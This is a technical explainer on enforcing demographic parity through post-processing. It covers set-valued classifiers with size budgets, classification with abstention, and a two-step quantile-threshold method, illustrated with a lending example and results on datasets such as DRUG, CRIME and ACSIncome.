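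This rule is simpler than the single-label rule, which picks the label with the highest adjusted value, because it compares each label with its own threshold and ignores the others. The no-ties assumption is therefore weaker. It requires that no single value of p_k be common within a group, but it places no condition on the differences between labels. The rule can return an empty set. For example, if ten labels all have a probability of 0.1 for some person and every threshold is 0.2, that person gets no label.

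### What parity costs in set size

The flat distributions in the lending example lead to simple formulas. For average sizes between 1 and 1.75, the risk is

(λ² − 0.02)/0.8 without parity, and (λ² − 0.01)/0.8 with parity,

where λ = 0.9 − 0.4β. Parity therefore adds 0.0125 to the risk at every one of these sizes, or 125 missed labels per 10,000 applicants, which is the same as for single labels.

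| Classifier | Average size | Thresholds for "will repay" in A and B | "Will repay" included in A and B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.2875 |
| Single label with parity | 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 50%, 50% | 0.3000 |
| Sets | 1.2 | 0.42, 0.42 | 72.5%, 47.5% | 0.1955 |
| Sets with parity | 1.2 | 0.52, 0.32 | 60%, 60% | 0.2080 |
| Larger sets with parity | 1.23 | 0.51, 0.31 | 61.5%, 61.5% | 0.1955 |

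The bank can restore the old risk by increasing the average set size from 1.20 to about 1.23. It then returns both labels for 23% of applicants instead of 20%, leaving another 300 cases per 10,000 undecided to avoid 125 missed labels. A small increase in the average size reduces the lowest achievable risk by that increase times the multiplier λ. Here λ is about 0.41, so avoiding one missed label takes about 2.4 extra labels. This number rises as the sets grow, because the bank adds the most useful labels first.

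### Fitting the sets and what the theorems guarantee

The bank fits the rule in the same steps as for single labels, but now minimises the sample version of the new H,

Ĥ(λ, γ) = Σ_k Σ_s (1/N_s) Σ_i ( π̂_s [p̂_k(X_i, s) − λ] − γ_ks )₊ + λβ,

under the same conditions on λ and γ. A new person's set contains every label whose score is at least λ̂ + γ̂_ks/π̂_s. With two labels and two groups, the bank has to find three free numbers, and with five labels and five groups it has to find 21. Cohen and colleagues also offer a faster two-step method that avoids this minimisation but gives up some accuracy.

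They prove that, for any data distribution and any scores, the fitted classifier Γ̂ satisfies

E[U(Γ̂)] ≤ CK/√N and E| size(Γ̂) − β | ≤ CK/√N.

The size guarantee is new, but it holds for the same reason as the parity guarantee, since counting the labels in a set doesn't require knowing the outcome. The proof is more direct than for single labels because each inclusion rate depends on only one threshold. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality therefore applies to each label and group separately, which avoids the difficulty with combined comparisons among three or more labels.

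The errors are small in practice. With 1,000 unlabeled people from each group, the lending bank's gap for each label would be about as large as when the classifier returns single labels, and the average number of labels per person would vary around 1.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.009.

The constant C in the unfairness bound must depend on the smallest group's population share, although it is called universal in the theorem. The proof first obtains an error of order 1/√N_min, where N_min is the size of the smallest group in the unlabeled sample. Replacing N_min by N brings in that group's population share, as it did for single labels. For any N, a group can be so rare that a sample of size N contains only one of its members on average. The bank then can't learn where to put that group's thresholds, so the unfairness stays large however big N is, whereas CK/√N would shrink to zero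 if C were universal.

The size bound doesn't need to depend on how small the smallest group is, although the published proof uses the same argument. A rare group's thresholds may be badly wrong, but the group contributes little to the average size. Weighting each group's error by its population share removes this dependence, though the resulting bound does depend on the number of groups.

The accuracy theorem concerns the fair-risk, which now includes a charge for size as well as for unfairness:

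fair-risk(Γ) = R(Γ) + λ [size(Γ) − β] + Σ_k Σ_s γ_ks P(k ∈ Γ(X, s) | S = s).

Without the charge for size, a classifier could appear better than the optimum simply by returning larger sets. Each label that is wrongly included or left out adds the distance between its true conditional probability and its threshold, weighted by the group's share. Cohen and colleagues bound the excess fair-risk by a constant times

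1/√N + the largest score error,

where the error is the largest over all people in a group, averaged over labeled samples. This is a demanding requirement, because a model can be accurate for almost everyone and still be far off for a few unusual applicants. The proof does not seem to need it. At an intermediate step, the bound contains only the average score error, which the authors then replace with the largest one.

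### Is a size budget easier to choose than a tolerance?

Cohen and colleagues present their framework as an alternative to approximate parity. They argue that a tolerance ε is often arbitrary and hard to interpret, whereas the size of the output has a direct meaning. The user keeps exact parity and reduces the risk by accepting larger sets of labels instead of some unfairness.

If every applicant gets at least one label, an average of β = 1.2 labels per applicant means that 20% get both, so the bank can work out how many loan officers it needs. A tolerance of 0.10 has no such practical meaning. β is less informative when there are many labels, since an average of two may mean two for everyone or one for most people and a long list for a few.

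The size budget β limits how many labels the classifier may return, while the tolerance ε limits how differently it may treat the groups. If exact parity loses too much accuracy even at the largest set size a bank can handle, the bank still has to decide whether to allow some unfairness. A size budget is most natural where the set is the final product, such as a list of tags for an image. A loan application eventually needs a yes or a no, so returning both answers only postpones the decision.

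### Declining to answer

With two labels, returning both gives no information about the outcome, so it amounts to declining to answer. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, study this option for two labels and any number of groups. Their classifier can approve, deny or abstain. When it abstains, the bank passes the case to a person.

Abstention alone doesn't produce parity and can make the disparity worse. Suppose the bank declines to answer for the 20% of each group with repayment probabilities closest to one half. Among the applicants who get an answer, it approves 65.6% in A and 34.4% in B. The gap grows from 25 to 31 percentage points because the two groups differed least among the applicants it removed. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates in fair classification, reports that abstaining always reduced the error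 rate but had an erratic effect on demographic parity. According to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), Jones and co-authors showed that abstention can reduce accuracy for some groups even when it improves overall accuracy.

Schreuder and Chzhen therefore impose two constraints.

- The classifier answers for a chosen share α_s of each group s.
- Among the people who get an answer, the approval rate is the same in every group.

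When the classifier may decline to answer, the goal is to minimise the probability of a wrong answer among the people who get one. This risk is a fraction whose denominator, the overall share of people who get an answer, normally depends on the classifier. Fixing the answer rates makes the denominator constant, so the problem again splits into a separate decision for each person.

The optimal rule has two cut-offs in each group. For numbers r_s and c_s that come from the multipliers, and answer rates below one, it can be written as

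- deny if p₁(x, s) < r_s,
- approve if p₁(x, s) > 1 − r_s + c_s,
- decline to answer otherwise.

A denial is wrong with probability p₁. The rule accepts an error probability of at most r_s for a denial and at most r_s − c_s for an approval. The shift c_s produces parity and centers the interval in which the classifier declines to answer at (1 + c_s)/2.

If the bank answers for 80% of each group, it declines to answer for applicants with scores between 0.52 and 0.68 in A and between 0.32 and 0.48 in B. These are the same applicants who got both labels under set-valued parity with a β of 1.2. Their scores are the closest to 0.60 in A and 0.40 in B, the cut-offs for exact parity without abstention.

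The two approaches give different results when the classifier answers more often for one group than for another. A bank may want it to answer less often for a disadvantaged group so that a person reviews more of that group's applications. If the classifier answers for 90% of one group and 70% of another, and approves half of the answered cases in each, it approves 45% of all applicants in the first group and 35% in the second. It still satisfies the parity constraint, which counts only people who get an answer.

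### Computing the cut-offs and what is distribution-free

To fit the rule, Schreuder and Chzhen solve a linear program on the unlabeled sample. It has one variable for each record, which measures how much the objective gains if the classifier answers for that record instead of abstaining. This variable must be at least zero, at least the gain from a denial and at least the gain from an approval. Each group adds two variables, the multipliers for the answer rate and for parity. With 2,000 records from two groups, the program has 2,004 variables, and most entries in its constraint matrix are zero, so standard solvers are fast. With only a few groups, a grid search can also work.

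The guarantees for the answer rates and for parity hold for any data distribution and any scores. With high probability, the errors in both shrink like one over the square root of the number of unlabeled people in each group. The parity bound also grows as the answer rate falls, because there are fewer people with answers to compare.

An answer rate depends on two cut-offs, so its sampling error can be twice that of a single cut-off. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and 95% confidence, the proof guarantees answer rates within about 0.10 of their targets, although a typical error at an answer rate of 80% is about 0.013. The published parity bound is even looser. In the same example it is about 1.1, but two rates can differ by at most 1.

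Accuracy again depends on the scores. The excess-risk bound contains three times the average error in the repayment score, divided by the overall answer rate, plus sampling terms. It applies to the ordinary risk among answered cases, so it doesn't need the fair-risk. It requires the no-ties assumption for the true conditional probabilities, and answer rates that are neither too low nor extremely close to one.

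Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, extend this approach to any number of labels with one method for parity, abstention and combinations of constraints. Their classifier draws its answer at random, though the probabilities become highly concentrated on one answer as the unlabeled sample grows. They also sketch a version that returns a set of labels, including each label with its own probability. Risk and average set size are both linear in these probabilities, so the same optimisation applies, but they don't work out the theory for this version.

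In their analysis, a limit on how often the classifier abstains can be guaranteed without good scores, because it depends only on the classifier's outputs. The same is true of parity when the sensitive attribute is available. If a user instead limits the error rate and minimises abstentions, the bound on the error-rate constraint includes the error in the scores, because the unlabeled sample doesn't show which answers were wrong.

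### What declining to answer buys

In the lending example with parity, if the bank answers for a share α of each group, the error rate among those answers is

0.1 + 0.2α.

If the classifier answers for every applicant, its error rate is 30%. If it declines to answer for 6.25% of applicants, the rate falls to 28.75%, the same as for the Bayes classifier without parity. If it declines to answer for 20%, the rate is 26%.

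Schreuder and Chzhen describe this as bypassing the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. That is true compared with an unconstrained classifier that answers for everyone. But an unconstrained classifier that also declines to answer for 20% of each group has an error rate of 24.4%, so parity still adds 1.6 percentage points to the error rate. The bank has offset that increase by declining to answer in difficult cases.

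The experiments on real data follow the same pattern. They used the Adult census data and a German credit dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and varied the share of people on whom the classifier abstained from 1% to 20%. On Adult, the fair classifier with logistic regression scores matched and then exceeded the original model's accuracy at moderately low abstention rates. On the German data, abstaining on 1% was enough to maintain accuracy while greatly improving parity. That dataset has only 1,000 records, of which 200 were used for testing, so 1% is about two people and the results varied widely between runs.

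On Adult, the procedure missed some of its target answer rates when random forests produced tied scores and no noise was added. Adding noise of up to 0.001 corrected this with little effect on accuracy.

These figures exclude the cases that the classifier declines to decide. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that someone will decide them accurately and fairly, and warn users not to overlook this assumption. In the lending example, accuracy and fairness conflict. Suppose a loan officer knows every applicant's repayment probability and approves those above one half. The applicants left to the officer all have probabilities above 0.52 in A and below 0.48 in B, so the officer approves every one from A and none from B. Overall, the bank approves 60% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 20 percentage points, even though its automated decisions satisfy parity exactly.

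## Can an unfair set of labels be corrected without an optimiser?

A bank has to minimise a function of several multipliers at once to fit the optimal fair sets. The two-step method of Cohen and colleagues needs only sorting and counting. It first builds the best sets of the target size without the parity constraint, then adjusts each label's thresholds until every group receives that label equally often.

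### Step one: get the size right

The first step is the rule of Denis and Hebiri, with its one common threshold for all people and labels. For any threshold t, let

G(t) = Σ_k P(p_k(X, S) ≥ t).

G(t) is the average set size at threshold t. If the predicted probabilities are continuously distributed, G falls from K to zero without jumps, so some threshold t_β gives an average size of exactly β.

Denis and Hebiri prove that if the bank estimates t_β from N unlabeled records, the average set size misses β by on the order of K/√N. The unlabeled records don't have to include examples of every label. In one experiment, they classified plant leaves from 100 species, using 1,000 leaves to train the scores and 200, or two per species on average, to find the threshold. With random forest scores and a β of 2, the average set size was 2.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over 100 runs. The sets missed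 the true species 18% of the time, while the best single-label classifier was wrong 40% of the time.

Unlabeled records can also improve accuracy here. In ordinary two-label classification the threshold is always one half, but t_β depends on the population and has to be learned. *Minimax semi-supervised confidence sets for multi-class classification* (Chzhen, Denis and Hebiri, 2019) shows that methods using only n labeled records can't achieve a faster rate than 1/√n, even when very few probabilities lie near the threshold, whereas methods that also use enough unlabeled records can.

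### Step two: equalise each label

The sets from step one include label k for some share of the whole population,

β_k = P(p_k(X, S) ≥ t_β).

The second step keeps this overall rate and imposes it on every group. In group s, the bank replaces t_β with the threshold t_ks that satisfies

P(p_k(X, s) ≥ t_ks | S = s) = β_k.

This threshold is a quantile of the group's own probabilities for label k. If β_k is 30%, each group's threshold is the cutoff for the top 30% of those probabilities in that group.

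Parity holds exactly because every group now receives label k at the rate β_k. The average set size is also exact, since in each group it is the sum of the β_k, which equals G(t_β) = β. This argument does not depend on where the rates came from, so the second step can correct any set-valued classifier of average size β. It needs only the classifier's K inclusion rates and the probabilities in each group.

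### Fitting it with sorted scores

On real data, the bank uses scores in place of the true conditional probabilities and proceeds as follows.

1. Score every unlabeled record for every label, adding a little noise to break ties.
2. Sort all NK scores together and find the threshold that Nβ of them exceed.
3. For each label, compute the share β̂_k of all records whose score exceeds this threshold.
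4. For each label and group, sort the group's scores and place the group's threshold so that a share β̂_k of them reaches it, up to rounding.

A new person's set then contains every label whose score reaches the threshold for that label and the person's group. Cohen and colleagues prove the same distribution-free bounds of CK/√N on unfairness and size error as for the optimal sets. C again has to depend on the smallest group's share.

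The proof is shorter because it has no minimisation to analyse. In the unlabeled sample, each group's inclusion rate is within 1/N_s of β̂_k, so the rates of two groups differ by at most 2/N_min. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between each group's sample and population rates, which the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds for any thresholds the bank chooses. Summing the same errors over the labels bounds the error in the set's size.

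The factor K is larger than necessary for parity, because the published proof bounds the largest error over all labels by the sum of the errors. Adding up the probabilities that each label's error is large instead gives a factor that grows only like the square root of log K. With 100 labels and two groups of 1,000 people, this bounds the average unfairness at about 0.12, while summing the errors gives a bound above 1.

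### What it saves

Cohen and colleagues estimate that the two-step method takes on the order of K|S|N operations for K labels, |S| groups and N records. A solver repeats work of this order in each of its T iterations, and the work per iteration can itself grow with K, |S| and N. For BFGS, a widely used general-purpose solver, they estimate at least T(K|S|)³N operations. With 10 labels, five groups and 100,000 records, these estimates give about 5 million operations for the two-step method and at least 12.5 billion per iteration for BFGS.

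The comparison probably overstates the two-step method's advantage. Sorting adds a factor of log N, although a single quantile can be found without a full sort. The estimate for the solver also looks pessimistic, since the slopes it needs are inclusion rates, which can be counted in one pass through the scores. But the solver still has to make that pass many times, and unlike the two-step method, it needs a stopping rule. If it stops too early, some unfairness remains even in the sample.

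### A test for optimality

Cohen and colleagues warn that the two-step sets may have higher risk than the optimal fair sets. Both use group quantiles as thresholds, so they can differ only in the rates β_k. The two-step method takes its rates from sets built without the parity constraint, and those rates may not be the best once parity is imposed.

The formula for the optimal thresholds, t_ks = λ + γ_ks/π_s, gives a way to check whether a fair rule has the lowest possible risk for its size. Because the γ_ks sum to zero over the groups, the average threshold, weighted by group share, is λ for every label. Conversely, suppose a rule satisfies parity, has average size β, and has thresholds whose weighted average is the same λ for every label. Then the values γ_ks = π_s(t_ks − λ) sum to zero over the groups, and the rule minimises the Lagrangian with these values, so no other fair rule of that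 size has a lower risk.

The average threshold for a label measures how much the risk falls when the bank includes that label slightly more often. To include label k for another 1% of every group, the bank has to lower each group's threshold slightly. The people it adds have probabilities close to their group's threshold, so the risk falls by about 1% of the average threshold. If one label has a higher average threshold than another, the bank can reduce the risk by including the first more often and the second less often, while keeping the size and parity the same.

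If a group has no probabilities near its threshold, the threshold can move within that gap without changing any set. The averages then need to agree only for at least one choice of thresholds within the gaps.

In the lending example with a β of 1.2, the two-step method passes the test. Step one includes "will repay" for 60% of all applicants, and the cutoffs for the top 60% of each group are the optimal thresholds, 0.52 in A and 0.32 in B. The same is true of "will default". The method finds the optimal thresholds because the probabilities are equally spread out in both groups, so closing the gap moves the two thresholds equally far in opposite directions.

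### An example where the shortcut is not optimal

Now suppose the groups also differ in spread. The repayment probability is still uniform between 0.2 and 1 in A, but in B it is uniform between 0 and 0.4. The groups are equally large and β is 1.

Step one gives a common threshold of 0.5. This labels 62.5% of group A and nobody in group B "will repay", which is 31.25% of people overall. Step two therefore labels the top 31.25% of each group "will repay" and everyone else "will default".

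| Rule | Thresholds for "will repay" in A and B | "Will repay" included in A and B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.500, 0.500 | 62.5%, 0% | 0.2438 |
| Two-step | 0.750, 0.275 | 31.25%, 31.25% | 0.3336 |
| Optimal with parity | 0.733, 0.267 | 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.3333 |

The two-step thresholds for "will repay" average 0.5125. Those for "will default" are 0.25 in A and 0.725 in B, which average 0.4875. Since the averages differ, the rule isn't optimal, and the bank should include "will repay" more often. If it includes "will repay" for a share r of each group, the averages are 0.7 − 0.6r for "will repay" and 0.3 + 0.6r for "will default". Both equal 0.5 when r is one third.

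*Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) derives a formula for the increase in risk caused by enforcing parity with two labels. The formula confirms these figures, giving an increase of 0.0896, or 896 extra mistakes per 10,000 applicants. The shortcut adds fewer than three more. Its answers differ from the optimal rule's for about 208 applicants in 10,000, but these applicants are all so close to the optimal thresholds that the differences barely change the total risk.

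### When the shortcut could be costly

Cohen and colleagues give no general bound on the extra risk, and their accuracy theorem covers only the optimal sets. The extra risk can be large in an extreme population. Suppose repayment probabilities are uniform between 0.50 and 0.52 in A and between 0 and 0.02 in B, again with equal groups and a β of 1. Step one includes "will repay" for everyone in A and nobody in B, so step two includes it for half of each group. Half of B gets "will repay" although almost none of them would repay, and the risk rises from 0.25 to 0.495. Giving everyone "will default" also satisfies parity, with a risk of only 0.26.

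The first step counted everyone in A towards the rate for "will repay", although the two labels were almost equally likely to be correct for them. In B, "will repay" was almost always wrong. The shortcut is therefore risky when a label's probability is just above the common threshold for most of one group and far below it for another. It is safer when only a small and roughly equal share of each group has probabilities near that group's threshold.

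The average thresholds also limit the damage. Each inclusion that moves from one label to another reduces the risk by at most the difference between the highest and lowest averages, and the gain shrinks as more of them move. At most β inclusions per person can move. The extra risk of the two-step method is therefore no larger than

β × (highest average threshold − lowest average threshold).

In the example with 31.25%, this limit is 0.025, about a hundred times the true loss. In the extreme population the averages are 0.26 and 0.74, so the limit is 0.48, a clear warning to the bank. The bank can calculate the averages from unlabeled data, but it must use scores in place of the true conditional probabilities. The test can therefore detect a poor choice of rates but not poor scores.

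### Equalise first, then choose the size

If the test fails, the bank still doesn't need a solver. It can reverse the two steps.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the optimal rule for fair predictions of a number, such as a salary. The rule finds a candidate's rank within their own group, looks up the predicted salary at that rank in every group, and averages these salaries, weighted by the groups' shares. People with the same rank in different groups then get the same prediction. Gaucher and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the most accurate fair classifier applies this rule to the probability of the favourable label and approves everyone whose averaged value is at least one half.

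Neither paper deals with sets of labels, but the optimality test extends the idea to them. For each label, the bank replaces a person's score with the average of the scores at the same rank in every group. It then includes every label whose averaged score reaches one common threshold λ, chosen so that the average set size is β. People exactly at the threshold for a label have an averaged score of λ, which is the average of the group thresholds. The rule therefore passes the test for every label and is optimal, provided the scores equal the true conditional probabilities.

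In the example with 31.25%, an applicant from A with a repayment probability of 0.74 ranks above 67.5% of group A. The applicant at the same rank in B has a probability of 0.27. The average of the two probabilities is 0.505, so the optimal set labels the applicant from A "will repay". The two-step method labels the same applicant "will default", because 0.74 is below its threshold of 0.75.

The reversed method also needs only sorted lists, so it takes about as much computation as the two-step method. Since the averaged scores have the same distribution in every group, any common threshold satisfies parity, and the bank can change the set size later by moving λ. With estimated distributions, parity holds approximately. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, for any data distribution and any starting scores, the expected gap between two groups at the worst possible threshold is at most 6/√(N_min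 + 1), where N_min is the size of the smaller group's unlabeled sample. With 1,000 people in each group, the bound is 0.19.

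## How well do the methods work on data?

The constants in the theorems are far too large to predict the parity gap a user will see, and no theorem can predict how much accuracy enforcing parity will lose on a particular population. Users need experiments to estimate both. In the experiments described here, the post-processing methods are always given each person's group.

### Simulated data with six labels

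Denis and colleagues began with simulated data so that they could control the unfairness. Each simulated person has 20 features and one of six equally common labels, and the features for each label follow a separate mixture of ten normal distributions. A person belongs to group 1 with probability p if they have one of the first three labels, and with probability 1 − p otherwise. At the default p of 0.75, each of the first three labels makes up 25% of group 1 and 8.3% of the other group, so even a classifier that predicted every label correctly would have an unfairness of 0.167.

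Each of the 30 repetitions used 5,000 simulated people: 3,000 to train a random forest, 1,000 without labels to fit the correction, and 1,000 to test the result. The tolerances were 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15.

The uncorrected forest's unfairness was around 0.15, so a tolerance of 0.15 changed very little. The stricter tolerances reduced unfairness to roughly the requested level, with some loss of accuracy. Denis and colleagues also varied p from 0.5 to 0.99. The correction helped most where group and label were most closely linked. It left the forest unchanged where the forest already met the tolerance, as the theory predicts.

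At a tolerance of zero, a method that works as intended should still show an average measured disparity of 0.05 to 0.06 here. Chance variation in the 1,000 test records alone contributes about 0.04 on average, and fitting the correction on another 1,000 records adds an error of similar size. Repeating the experiment 30 times makes the average more precise but doesn't lower it.

### Training and correcting on the same records

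The correction could increase unfairness when Denis and colleagues fitted it on the same records they used to train the forest. They used 80% of the simulated records for both steps and tested on the remaining 20%. Accuracy was also lower, although the forest had 1,000 more training records than when they fitted the correction on separate records.

A correction can backfire in this way with a random forest, because the forest partly memorises the outcomes of the people it was trained on. Suppose that in the bank's training data, 60% of the people in group A and 40% in group B repaid their loans. The forest gives everyone who repaid a score between 0.75 and 0.95, and everyone who defaulted a score between 0.05 and 0.25. To approve half of each group in the training data, the bank has to raise the cut-off for A above 0.75 and lower the cut-off for B below 0.25.

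The forest was not trained on the outcomes of new applicants, so it gives them less extreme scores, say between 0.3 and 0.7 in both groups. After the correction, the bank refuses every new applicant in A and approves every one in B. Its unfairness on new applicants is then 1, compared with 0.2 on the training data before the correction. The same thing probably happened in the real experiment, though to a much smaller degree, because a shift large enough to reverse a few confident predictions on the training data reverses far too many uncertain ones on other data.

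A user with few records could score each training record using only the trees that did not train on it. These scores look much more like the scores of new people. But the parity theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, because the two samples are still not independent.

### Drug use and crime rates

Denis and colleagues used two small public datasets for their tests on real data. DRUG describes 1,885 survey respondents by age, gender, education and personality measures. The task is to predict cannabis use in four categories, from "never" to "in the past day", and the sensitive attribute is whether the respondent has a college degree. CRIME describes 1,994 communities in the United States. The task is to predict which fifth a community falls in when communities are ranked by violent crime rate, and the sensitive attribute is a binary variable for ethnicity. Both datasets also have a version with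 two labels.

The correction was tested on three kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests and LightGBM, a gradient boosting method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Over 30 repetitions with tolerances from 0 to 0.3, unfairness came close to the requested level for all three. Accuracy rose slightly as the tolerance increased.

They then compared their method with three others.

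- Fair-projection, which Alghamdi and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (2022), is also a post-processing method. It multiplies a trained model's probabilities by correction factors and can handle several labels.
- The reductions method in the software package fairlearn works during training. It turns the fairness problem into a series of ordinary training problems with reweighted data.
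- Adversarial training also works during training. A second neural network learns alongside the main one and pushes it towards less biased predictions.

With two labels, the method of Denis and colleagues was about as fair as the reductions method. It was similarly accurate with logistic regression and gradient boosting, and more accurate with random forests. It was also fairer and more accurate than adversarial training, and ran much faster than both methods. Fair-projection had competitive accuracy at tolerances of 0.1 and above but did not get as close to exact parity. With several labels, the only comparison was with Fair-projection, which was again less fair at a similar accuracy. These results are more impressive because the other methods were trained on all the labeled data, while Denis and colleagues had to set some of it aside.

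Fair-projection may fall short at exact parity because it aims for fair probabilities, and these don't always give fair labels. Suppose the average probability of repayment is 0.55 in both groups. If everyone in one group has a probability of 0.55, the bank approves them all. If half of the other group has a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.15, the bank approves only half of that group.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the methods' settings for trading accuracy against fairness are on different scales. For example, the reductions method ran with values from 0.0001 to 10, and Fair-projection with values from 0 to 0.9. Second, adversarial training needs its own neural network, so its lower accuracy may come from that network rather than from how it enforces fairness.

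### Larger comparisons

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that researchers throughout the field have distorted comparisons by often comparing methods that start from models of different quality or allow different levels of unfairness.

Their remedy, which they call unprocessing, is to take a model that a fairness method has produced and choose new cut-offs for each group that make it as accurate as possible, without regard to fairness. This shows how good the model's scores are. They can then pick the model with the best scores, post-process it to any level of unfairness and compare it with every other model at that level.

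Researchers trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from a United States census survey, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. Further tests, including some on a survey of medical spending, brought the total to 11,000 models.

In every case, Cruz and Hardt selected the single model with the most accurate unprocessed predictions and adjusted its group cut-offs. The result matched or beat all the other models at every level of unfairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The selected model always used gradient boosting. On three of the five census tasks, it had been trained with a fairness method, which had apparently improved its scores. Methods that act before or during training can therefore still be useful as a way to improve scores, but they can be slow. The main reductions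 algorithm took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

Cruz and Hardt tested equalized odds, not demographic parity, so their corrections needed outcome labels. Their result probably carries over to demographic parity, because they attribute it to the quality of the scores. They suggest that gradient boosting on tabular data gets close to the true conditional probabilities, and that post-processing such scores is close to optimal. The accuracy bounds for demographic parity also depend on scores being close to these probabilities. Neither the explanation nor the experiments cover images or text, where scores may be much worse.

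Jiang and Dobriban (2025) provide a more direct test in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*. They developed a method for satisfying several fairness criteria at once and compared it with other methods, including LinearPost, the linear program of Xian and Zhao. In each of 50 repetitions, they trained a neural network on 30% of the records, fitted the corrections on 35% and tested on the remaining 35%. They used two groups in COMPAS and five in ACSIncome, with a tolerance of 0.05.

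| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Unfairness | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Uncorrected | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | LinearPost | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| ACSIncome | Uncorrected | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| ACSIncome | LinearPost | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

LinearPost removed more than three quarters of the unfairness on both datasets and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. The average unfairness of 0.06 is slightly above the tolerance, which fits a guarantee that allows some overshoot. Individual runs varied more on COMPAS (standard deviation 0.03) than on the much larger ACSIncome (0.01).

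The last column shows that the gap in precision grew on both datasets, a side effect of parity lowering the cut-off in one group and raising it in the other. Precision is the share of people with a positive prediction whose outcome is positive, such as the share of a bank's approved applicants who repay. LinearPost was not set to control this gap. Jiang and Dobriban's own method kept four gaps near 0.05 at once, including this one, but accuracy fell to 0.61 on COMPAS and 0.69 on ACSIncome. Very little of that loss is due to the method, since a classifier that they tuned on the test data reached only 0.62 and 0.69. Enforcing demographic parity alone reduced accuracy only slightly on these datasets.

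The results on ACSIncome deserve more weight than those on COMPAS. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement bias in it and outcome information leaking into its features. Faulty outcomes make the accuracy figures hard to interpret, but they matter less for the unfairness figures, which are calculated from predictions alone.

For two labels, these newer studies support the earlier results of Denis and colleagues, using datasets up to a thousand times as large. They provide little evidence about three or more labels. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues described most existing methods as tailored to two labels and hard to extend. Much of the comparison between methods for three or more labels still uses datasets the size of DRUG and CRIME.

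### Sets of labels

Cohen and colleagues presented their paper on set-valued classifiers in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, so other teams have had little time to repeat the experiments. Their baseline is the most accurate set-valued classifier of the target size without a parity constraint.

For the main simulation, Cohen and colleagues generated 10,000 people with four equally common labels and two groups very strongly linked to those labels. One group contained about 90% of the people with label 1 and 79% of those with label 3, but only 17% and 25% of those with labels 2 and 4. They trained gradient boosting on 40% of the records, fitted the correction on another 40% without labels and tested on the rest.

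Both the baseline and the corrected sets had the intended average size. The correction reduced unfairness by up to 0.8 and increased the risk slightly. When Cohen and colleagues ran the simulation with the true conditional probabilities instead of the scores, the results were only a little better, so 4,000 labeled records were enough to learn good scores in this population.

The baseline became less fair as the sets grew, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to sets amplifying bias. In the simulated population, for example, the most accurate two-label sets will often contain labels 1 and 3 in one group and labels 2 and 4 in the other. Each label then appears in most of one group's sets and few of the other's, so the gap between the groups approaches 1.

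A reduction of 0.8 isn't typical, because it is only possible when the baseline is very unfair. Unfairness also doesn't always rise with set size. In the lending example, the uncorrected gap was 25 percentage points both for single labels and for sets averaging 1.2 labels. In any population, the gap must fall to zero as the sets grow to include every label, because a classifier that always returns every label treats the groups alike.

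Cohen and colleagues also compared the solver for the optimal fair sets with the two-step method. The two had similar risk, size and unfairness, though the two-step method was sometimes slightly less fair. As they increased the number of labels, the two-step method became much faster than the solver.

The solver also became unstable when the sets were large enough for the risk to approach zero, and sometimes missed the constraints. One likely reason is that the remaining labels all have scores close to zero, so the thresholds lie among many closely spaced scores and a tiny error in a multiplier adds or removes many labels. The solver, L-BFGS-B, is also designed for smooth functions, but the function it minimises here has kinks. The two-step method was more robust, but it also did somewhat worse for very large sets. A user who needs large sets should therefore check the inclusion rates after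 fitting.

### What "near zero" means on a small test set

On DRUG, with the same four labels and two groups as before, Cohen and colleagues report that the corrected sets matched the baseline in risk and size and had near-zero unfairness. The two-step method gave similar results. But the dataset is so small that "near zero" needs interpretation.

The test set was 20% of the records, or 377 people. If the two groups are equally large and a label appears in 25% of the sets in both, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of about 0.045 from chance alone. Unfairness is the largest of four such differences, which by chance averages about 0.065. If the sets contain two labels on average, so that a typical label appears in half of them, the average is about 0.075. Groups of unequal size would make these figures larger.

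The correction also has sampling error, because it was fitted on data from only 754 unlabeled people. Including this error raises the two averages to about 0.08 and 0.09. So even if the method works exactly as the theory describes, its measured unfairness on DRUG should usually be below 0.15, and a value very close to zero in a single run would be partly luck.

The DRUG results, including those from the single-label experiments, can therefore show that the correction removes a large gap, but they can't distinguish exact parity from a true gap of 0.05. The simulation is more informative because it has 2,000 test records, so chance in the test set contributes only about 0.03 to the measured gap, which is small next to a reduction of 0.8.

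To reduce the contribution of chance to 0.01 at an inclusion rate of 25%, researchers would need about 16,000 test records (with or without outcomes), more than eight times as many as DRUG contains.

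## What if the sensitive attribute is missing or must stay private?

The parity guarantee holds for any scores because the bank can count its decisions by group and shift each group's scores separately. Both steps use the recorded sensitive attribute. A bank may lack it because applicants don't state it or because the law restricts its use. The guarantee the bank can still make depends on where the attribute is missing.

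- If the bank knows the attribute at decision time, it can give each group its own cut-off, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.
- If the bank knows the attribute only for the people in its calibration data, for example from a voluntary survey, it can't give new applicants a cut-off by group. It can still count how often a classifier approves each group in the survey.
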